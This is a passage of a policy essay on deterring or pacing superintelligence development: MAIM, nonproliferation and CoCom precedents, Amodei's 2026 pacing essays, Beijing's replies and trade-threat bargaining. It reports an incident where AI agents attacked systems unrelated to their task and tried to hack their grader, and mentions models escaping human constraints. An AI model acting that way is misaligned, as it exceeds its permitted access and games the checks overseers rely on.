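Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang had already built a plan around that threat. Their *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, argues that great powers would not wait while a rival built superintelligence. They would first disrupt the project covertly, then launch open cyberattacks, and finally strike data centres. If every government expected this, none would try to build it. The three call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the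 nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, while under MAIM it threatens to stop a project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, think the threat is credible because the size and heat of big data centres make them hard to bury, and because most labs have poor security.

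Critics first asked what would trigger an attack. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, and Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that China could tell which step should trigger one. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at fully automated AI research, in which AI systems design their successors with little human oversight. They add that deterrence can work without an exact line. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a devastating cyberattack without defining "devastating", and nobody has taken down the American power grid. It would still be hard for outsiders to tell whether a lab had crossed the proposed line, since the lab could automate nearly everything and keep a few people nominally in charge.

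A rival might also miss the project, or attack the wrong one. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), notes that DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials, partly because better algorithms had reduced the need for chips. He also imagines Washington mistaking a Chinese stockpile meant for a national cloud service for a dash to superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that any race would carry these dangers, and that MAIM would reduce them by adding inspections and regular talks. They expect automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, whereas David Abecassis, who later co-wrote the MIRI draft, thinks it might take days or weeks. If it happened that fast, no rival could respond in time. A treaty would fail for the same reason unless it stopped development well before that point, as MIRI's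 draft tries to do.

Sabotage could lead to war. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, which could make Beijing hesitate. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if labs became good at resisting covert sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a bid for total dominance is itself an aggressive act, and that governments will come to see it as one. That may justify an attack, but it does little to ease the worry that the attack would start a war.

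A team at the RAND Corporation led by Iskander Rehman raised a more basic objection. A government loses its project whether it gives up or is sabotaged, so it may as well try. Suppose that success would be worth 100 and that sabotage would leave the government only 10 worse off than giving up. Trying is then worthwhile if the chance of success is above 1 in 11. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that hardening a project against attack takes money and time, so the threat slows a determined racer even when it does not deter one. This seems right, but it makes MAIM more a way of gaining time than of keeping rivals from starting.

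Barnett and Scher (2025) say in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that the threat is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can sabotage it. A treaty would make that work easier to see. Hendrycks and Khoja largely agree, since they want verification in the more stable forms of MAIM and doubt that wary rivals would accept a halt without some means of stopping violations. The two plans differ mostly in their order. MIRI would have governments agree on limits and then threaten violators, while Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threats to push governments towards an agreement.

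*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also from RAND, proposes making the AI ecosystem more resilient instead of disrupting American progress. If a country could survive coming second, a breakout would be less tempting and sabotage less urgent.

### What happened to the nuclear outsiders

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left it. All four have nuclear weapons, though Israel does not confirm it.

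India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied. Canada then ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to tighten their export rules. India did not test again until 1998, although politics at home had much to do with the wait. It kept its weapons, and in 2008 the group exempted it from the rule that had shut it out of nuclear trade.

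Pakistan built centrifuges from designs stolen in Europe and bought parts through a network of front companies. The United States cut off aid in 1979 but restored it when it needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. It cut aid again in 1990, and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Israel faced much less pressure. France helped build its reactor at Dimona, and American visitors in the 1960s did not find the underground plutonium plant.

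North Korea is the clearest case of a delay. A 1994 agreement with the United States froze its known plutonium production for about eight years. After the agreement collapsed, North Korea withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Scher and colleagues concede that the UN sanctions that followed did not stop the programme.

So refusing technology and imposing sanctions probably delayed these countries by years, but did not make any of them disarm. Each had help from a supplier that broke with the others or had not yet seen the danger, and two benefited when the United States decided that other interests mattered more. Force has a similar record. The draft's precedents include the Stuxnet cyberattack, which wrecked many of Iran's centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes of June 2025. These damaged the programme without settling the dispute over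 it.

Four failures in half a century is a respectable record for nuclear weapons, because the world survived each of them. By MIRI's reasoning, the world could not survive even one failure to stop superintelligence. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes catastrophe as the most likely outcome if anyone builds it with present methods. A delay would still be valuable if it lasted until researchers had learned to control such systems. An embargo on chips is better suited to causing that delay than one on plutonium, because chips become outdated within a few years and the embargoed country would have to keep replacing them.

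### CoCom and the Soviet bloc

The longest test of technology denial is the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. From 1949 to 1994 the United States and its allies used it to keep communist countries from getting weapons, nuclear materials and civilian technology with military uses, including semiconductors.

The Soviet Union fell well behind in computing. IBM announced its System/360 computers in 1964, and the Soviet bloc's copies appeared only in the early 1970s. It is hard to say how much of the lag CoCom caused, since central planning also held the industry back. CoCom also had serious leaks. In the early 1980s a Japanese and a Norwegian company supplied the Soviet Union with machine tools and controls that could make quieter submarine propellers, and Western governments did not expose the sale for years.

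CoCom did much less to stop projects that a government made its top priority. The Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device in 1953 and launched the first satellite in 1957. China, which faced an even stricter embargo for part of the 1950s, tested an atomic bomb in 1964, four years after Moscow withdrew its experts.

An embargo seems to hold back a broad industry more than a single crash programme, such as a bomb project. Frontier AI currently depends on a broad industry, which favours an embargo. If better algorithms let a small team build frontier AI with far fewer chips, the work would be more like a crash programme, and an embargo would probably be less effective.

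### A small outsider and China

Many arguments about deterring outsiders do not distinguish China from a small country that imports its chips. A small country would be in a weak position against a coalition that included both the United States and China, because it could not make advanced chips, a large data centre would be visible, and nearly all its possible suppliers would be enforcing the embargo. Pakistan could look to China for help, but this country could not, because China would be part of the coalition. Scher and colleagues estimate that, without global enforcement, the next country might take a couple of years to reach the level at which the United States and China had halted. Cutting off its chips early should make this take considerably longer, unless the country already had a large stock of them or had nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

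China makes some of its own AI chips and trades heavily with the countries that would have to impose sanctions. It could also answer an air strike with nuclear weapons. Export controls may slow it, but nothing in the nuclear record suggests that they would force it to stop. The draft does not really try to coerce China, since it needs China as a founder and an enforcer. Scher and colleagues accept that no agreement is viable without both China and the United States. If Beijing refuses to sign, the plan lacks one of the two countries it depends on. If Beijing signs and cheats, it can veto inspections, and Washington would again have to rely on threatening sabotage. Beijing would have the same problem with an American government that cheated.

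The draft mentions some ways to restrain a great power without an attack. Each government could hold a switch that permanently disables the other's large clusters, or new chips could need a licence that several countries must regularly renew. The parties could also put important data centres in third countries that would seize them if the owner left the treaty. Scher and colleagues did not write any of these into the treaty's terms. The switches and licences would have to withstand tampering by a state that physically held the chips, and Scher and colleagues expect that technology to take two to five years to develop.

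## How the race-first position changed in 2026, and how Beijing answered

At the start of 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more doubtful about a treaty than he had been a year earlier. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that if one company held back, others would build it nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies held back, authoritarian governments would carry on, and without any "meaningful enforcement mechanism" he could not see how anyone would persuade them to stop.

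His forecast had also become much like Aschenbrenner's. He now thought that AI might be building its successors by itself within one or two years, and that the country leading at that point might widen its lead over all the others.

He thought at most a "slight moderation" in pace was possible. The United States and its allies would deny China chips and chip-making machines, and use the time gained to build AI more carefully. In a footnote, he limited this gain to a few years, because after that China would make its own chips.

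### A longer lead and a wider coalition

In May, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) set a target of a 12-to-24-month lead, so that China could not match an American model released in 2028 until 2029 or 2030. The upper end is the two years that Aschenbrenner wanted. To achieve this lead, Washington would have to stop Chinese labs from obtaining American chips and from copying American models through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Prosecutors had already charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, well short of the $10 billion that Amodei had thought too much to hide.

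Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety and expects them to go best when the United States is far ahead. It also objects to the word "race", because there is no finish line after which one side has won for good. That objection is hard to reconcile with the breakout argument, which depends on something like a finish line. If the contest never ends, a government that cheats gains an advantage but not a final victory, and a treaty is easier to sustain. Anthropic would presumably reply that a lead in AI compounds, since it expects better models to help build even better ones.

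In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing US Marines from the Second World War. He proposed a fuller version of his entente, whose members would share chips only with one another, align their safety rules and provide for mutual defence, to make staying out steadily less attractive to other countries.

Amodei's offer might well work on a country that needs to import its chips, but it offers less to Beijing because members would have to reject AI-powered repression. Aschenbrenner had been willing to guarantee noninterference in China's affairs, whereas Amodei's terms would require the Communist Party to give up methods it uses to govern. Amodei hoped that the whole world would eventually join, but the coalition would be well placed to contain and outcompete any regimes that refused, so for China his plan was mostly one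 of containment.

In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI developers pressed for a different approach, asking the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. Their letter, which amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* dates to 28 July, does not specify when to use that capacity. According to the think tank IFP, the employees claim in the letter that the companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would pose serious risks, and that having the option to slow down is a good way to deal with those risks.

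### What changed Amodei's mind

On 12 September Amodei joined the call for pacing. Amodei (2026) gives two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first is that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was doing more of the work of building AI. The second is an incident involving OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the program that was grading them.

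The incident did little damage, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of harm. In early 2025 he had told people who wanted a pause to produce convincing evidence of danger, and he treated the incident as such evidence. He concluded that developers should slow down, though he had learned nothing new about whether Beijing would keep an agreement.

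Amodei wants developers to take longer over each advance and have outside experts confirm that their models are safe, but he does not want them to stop training. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. He also thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones.

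His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of AI progress, with governments clearing the legal obstacles.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", and take the difficulty of verification seriously.

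On the third step, Amodei wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China" (ABC News, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). Yet he also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chip-making equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026). He expected these measures to widen the American lead significantly over three to five years (quoted in People's Daily Online, *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*, 2026).

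So Amodei would ask China to agree to slow down, and would slow it down anyway if it refused. Export controls achieve part of what a treaty would, without needing China's signature. Whether they can achieve enough depends on how much they slow China compared with how much the democracies slow themselves. The table shows this for an illustrative American lead of six months. It gives each country's speed as a fraction of today's and measures the lead in months of progress at today's speed.

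| American speed | Chinese speed | Lead after 2 years | Lead after 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 months | 6 months |
| 0.75 | 1 | None | China leads by 6 months |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 6 months | 6 months |
| 0.75 | 0.375 | 15 months | 24 months |

If the United States slows by a quarter and China does not, the United States loses its lead in two years. The lead survives if the controls slow China equally. To build a two-year lead in four years at that slower pace, the United States would have to hold China to half the American speed.

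The essay's timeline is also a problem for the plan. Amodei expects serious danger within 6 to 12 months but a much wider lead only in three to five years. Any US slowdown in the first year would therefore reduce the lead the United States already has, unless China slowed down too.

### How large the lead is

In May Anthropic estimated that American models were "at least several months ahead" of the best Chinese ones in intelligence. It called such estimates uncertain and did not name the test it had used. If "several" means six, the United States has a quarter of the lead Aschenbrenner wanted, and the six-month safety pause he had in mind would use up all of it. But a month's lead may matter more than it did in 2024. If AI research now moves twice as fast, a six-month lead represents as much progress as a year's lead did then.

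The gap in compute is far larger than the gap in models. Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans in which Huawei produces 4% as much total processing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also cites an estimate that with tighter controls the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI industry. Anthropic explains the small gap in models by distillation, smuggled chips and rented data centres, and expects the gap to grow if Washington stops all three. Anthropic may be partly right, but it also grants that Chinese labs have world-class researchers and are innovating under their constraints. If their own ideas account for much of their success, closing the loopholes will widen the lead by less than Anthropic hopes.

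### A pause, if China joins

By November Amodei was advocating laws that would limit the speed of AI progress, but he still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes people can build it safely. He restates his third step as coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls".

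The essay also addresses the objection that China would benefit from American caution. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports Amodei's answer that Washington has other ways to restrain China and that the American advantage is big enough to allow reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz agrees with this answer, despite thinking Anthropic's safety standards are far too low. It is convincing for precautions that take weeks, but much less so for the extra year or two that Amodei asked for in September, because that is longer than "several months".

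On 6 December, Amodei posted on X that the United States should not pause AI development alone but could join a global pause that included China. He called the chances of China joining "very low" and added "but we should try", according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). Betz's *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (2026) reports that the freeze would have to be verifiable. Even then, he doubted that it would last, and he preferred national regulation, chip controls and limits on distillation, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026).

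"Infeasible" and "very low" are nearly the same judgement, but "undesirable" is harder to reconcile with "we should try". One of his three November reasons no longer applies if China pauses too, because no authoritarian state would then get ahead, and that reason seems to have mattered most to him. He is therefore closer to the treaty-first camp on what would be desirable, but not on what is likely. Even a government in a trust dilemma would race when the odds of Chinese restraint are that low.

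### Beijing's reply

Beijing had stated conditions for talks before Amodei published his September essay. On 30 August Yuyuantantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, demanded that Washington first prove its AI companies are subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules. It also said the two sides would have to decide together what counts as a real security threat and what is only competition. The account often signals official thinking, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). Amodei's outside evaluators would partly meet the first condition if American law required them. His chip controls would be disputed under the second, because he defends them as security and Beijing sees them as competition.

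The commerce ministry complained about American "technological hegemony" on 9 September, three days before the essay appeared, in answer to American accusations about distillation. The complaint was therefore not a reply to the essay, though it is sometimes taken for one, including by Stan. In the same statement, the ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies and offered talks on equal terms, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

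Beijing replied officially on 14 September, when foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said fearmongering and "vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI, according to ABC News. The state-run Global Times was blunter and called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

The same newspaper interviewed three Chinese researchers. Xiang Ligang, who follows technology policy, said Amodei contradicts himself by admitting that pacing needs China's cooperation while trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models and would gain from restrictions on them. People's Daily Online, which carried the interviews, also quotes Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who once worked with Amodei. He thinks companies have strong incentives to make AI sound more dangerous than it is, because a firm is worth more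 if governments regard it as strategic infrastructure.

The commercial motive is a good reason to treat Anthropic's figures for the gap with care, but it does not settle whether a treaty would hold. Xiang's point is more serious. A government can restrain a rival and bargain with it at the same time, as Washington did when it kept up the CoCom embargo while signing nuclear treaties with Moscow. But those treaties left the two sides roughly equal, and Amodei wants the gap to grow. ABC News quoted Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asking what cooperation would look like if China had to accept limits on its compute. One answer is to share warnings about accidents, which helps both countries whoever is ahead. Limits on what each country may build are much harder to reconcile with a policy of widening the lead.

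There are some signs that Beijing takes loss of control seriously. The head of the Ministry of State Security has called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI risks. In November an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that leading models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. If China's leaders believe this, they have more reason to choose a bargain over racing alone, but a journal essay is weak evidence of what they would sign. Washington's position was also unclear. The day after Amodei called for pacing, Trump played down the idea and said that "whoever wins AI, wins".

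### What the summit produced

Trump and Xi were due to meet on 24 September, and before then the two governments had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. The White House then took steps towards further cooperation and a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and Amodei welcomed both. A hotline would let one government tell the other that an attack came from a runaway AI system and not from its own army. That would make accidental war less likely, but it would not limit training runs or let inspectors in.

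An agreement to slow AI was still only a proposal in the weeks that followed. IFP recommends that the two governments use their dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare verification measures. Meanwhile, Washington tightened its chip export controls again in November.

### Threatening trade to get a deal

In October 2026, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argued in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will never accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They concluded that Washington should offer a mutual deal and be ready to restrict trade to get Beijing to sign.

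Japan's eventual rejection of the 1922 naval ratio partly supports their premise, since it suggests that a great power may accept second place for some years but not forever. With AI, a few years might be enough to make second place permanent, so Beijing has more reason to refuse it from the start.

The offer and the threat belong together because a fair offer needs a much smaller threat. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that China values the present race at 5, a mutual deal at 4 and permanent second place at 1, and that throttled trade would reduce the value of racing by *t*. If refusing certainly brings throttling and signing certainly avoids it, China signs the mutual deal when *t* is above 1, but accepts permanent second place only when *t* is above 4.

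Neither outcome is certain in practice. Let *p* be the chance that Washington throttles trade if China refuses, and *q* the chance that it does so even if China signs. Refusing is then worth 5 − *pt* and signing the mutual deal 4 − *qt*, so China signs if

(*p* − *q*) × *t* > 1

The threat gives China a reason to sign only to the extent that signing makes Washington less likely to carry it out. If Washington would carry out the threat 80% of the time after a refusal and 30% of the time after a signature, *t* has to exceed 2 for China to sign. If Washington would throttle trade just as often either way, no threat is large enough.

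This exposes a weakness in Amodei's third step. He wants to keep the chip controls in place while Washington negotiates, and does not offer to relax them in return for a signature. Controls that stay whether or not China signs may slow it, but they give it no reason to sign. Goldstein and Salib propose a threat that Washington would drop if it got a deal. Beijing would have to believe that Washington would drop it, and American withdrawals from earlier agreements make that harder to believe.

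China could also retaliate. It answered American tariffs in 2025 by restricting exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets, and the two governments agreed to a truce that autumn. If throttling hurts the United States badly too, *p* falls and the threat weakens. Trade pressure is also slow. It might get China to negotiate over a year or two, but it would be a poor answer to a breakout that took nine months, so a deal reached this way would still need a faster way to stop cheating.

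The largest obstacle may be agreeing on what a "mutual" limit means. If both countries had to freeze their models at current levels, China would stay in second place permanently. Under a shared ceiling, China could draw level some months after the United States reached it, but Washington would have to give up the lead that Amodei and Aschenbrenner want it to extend.
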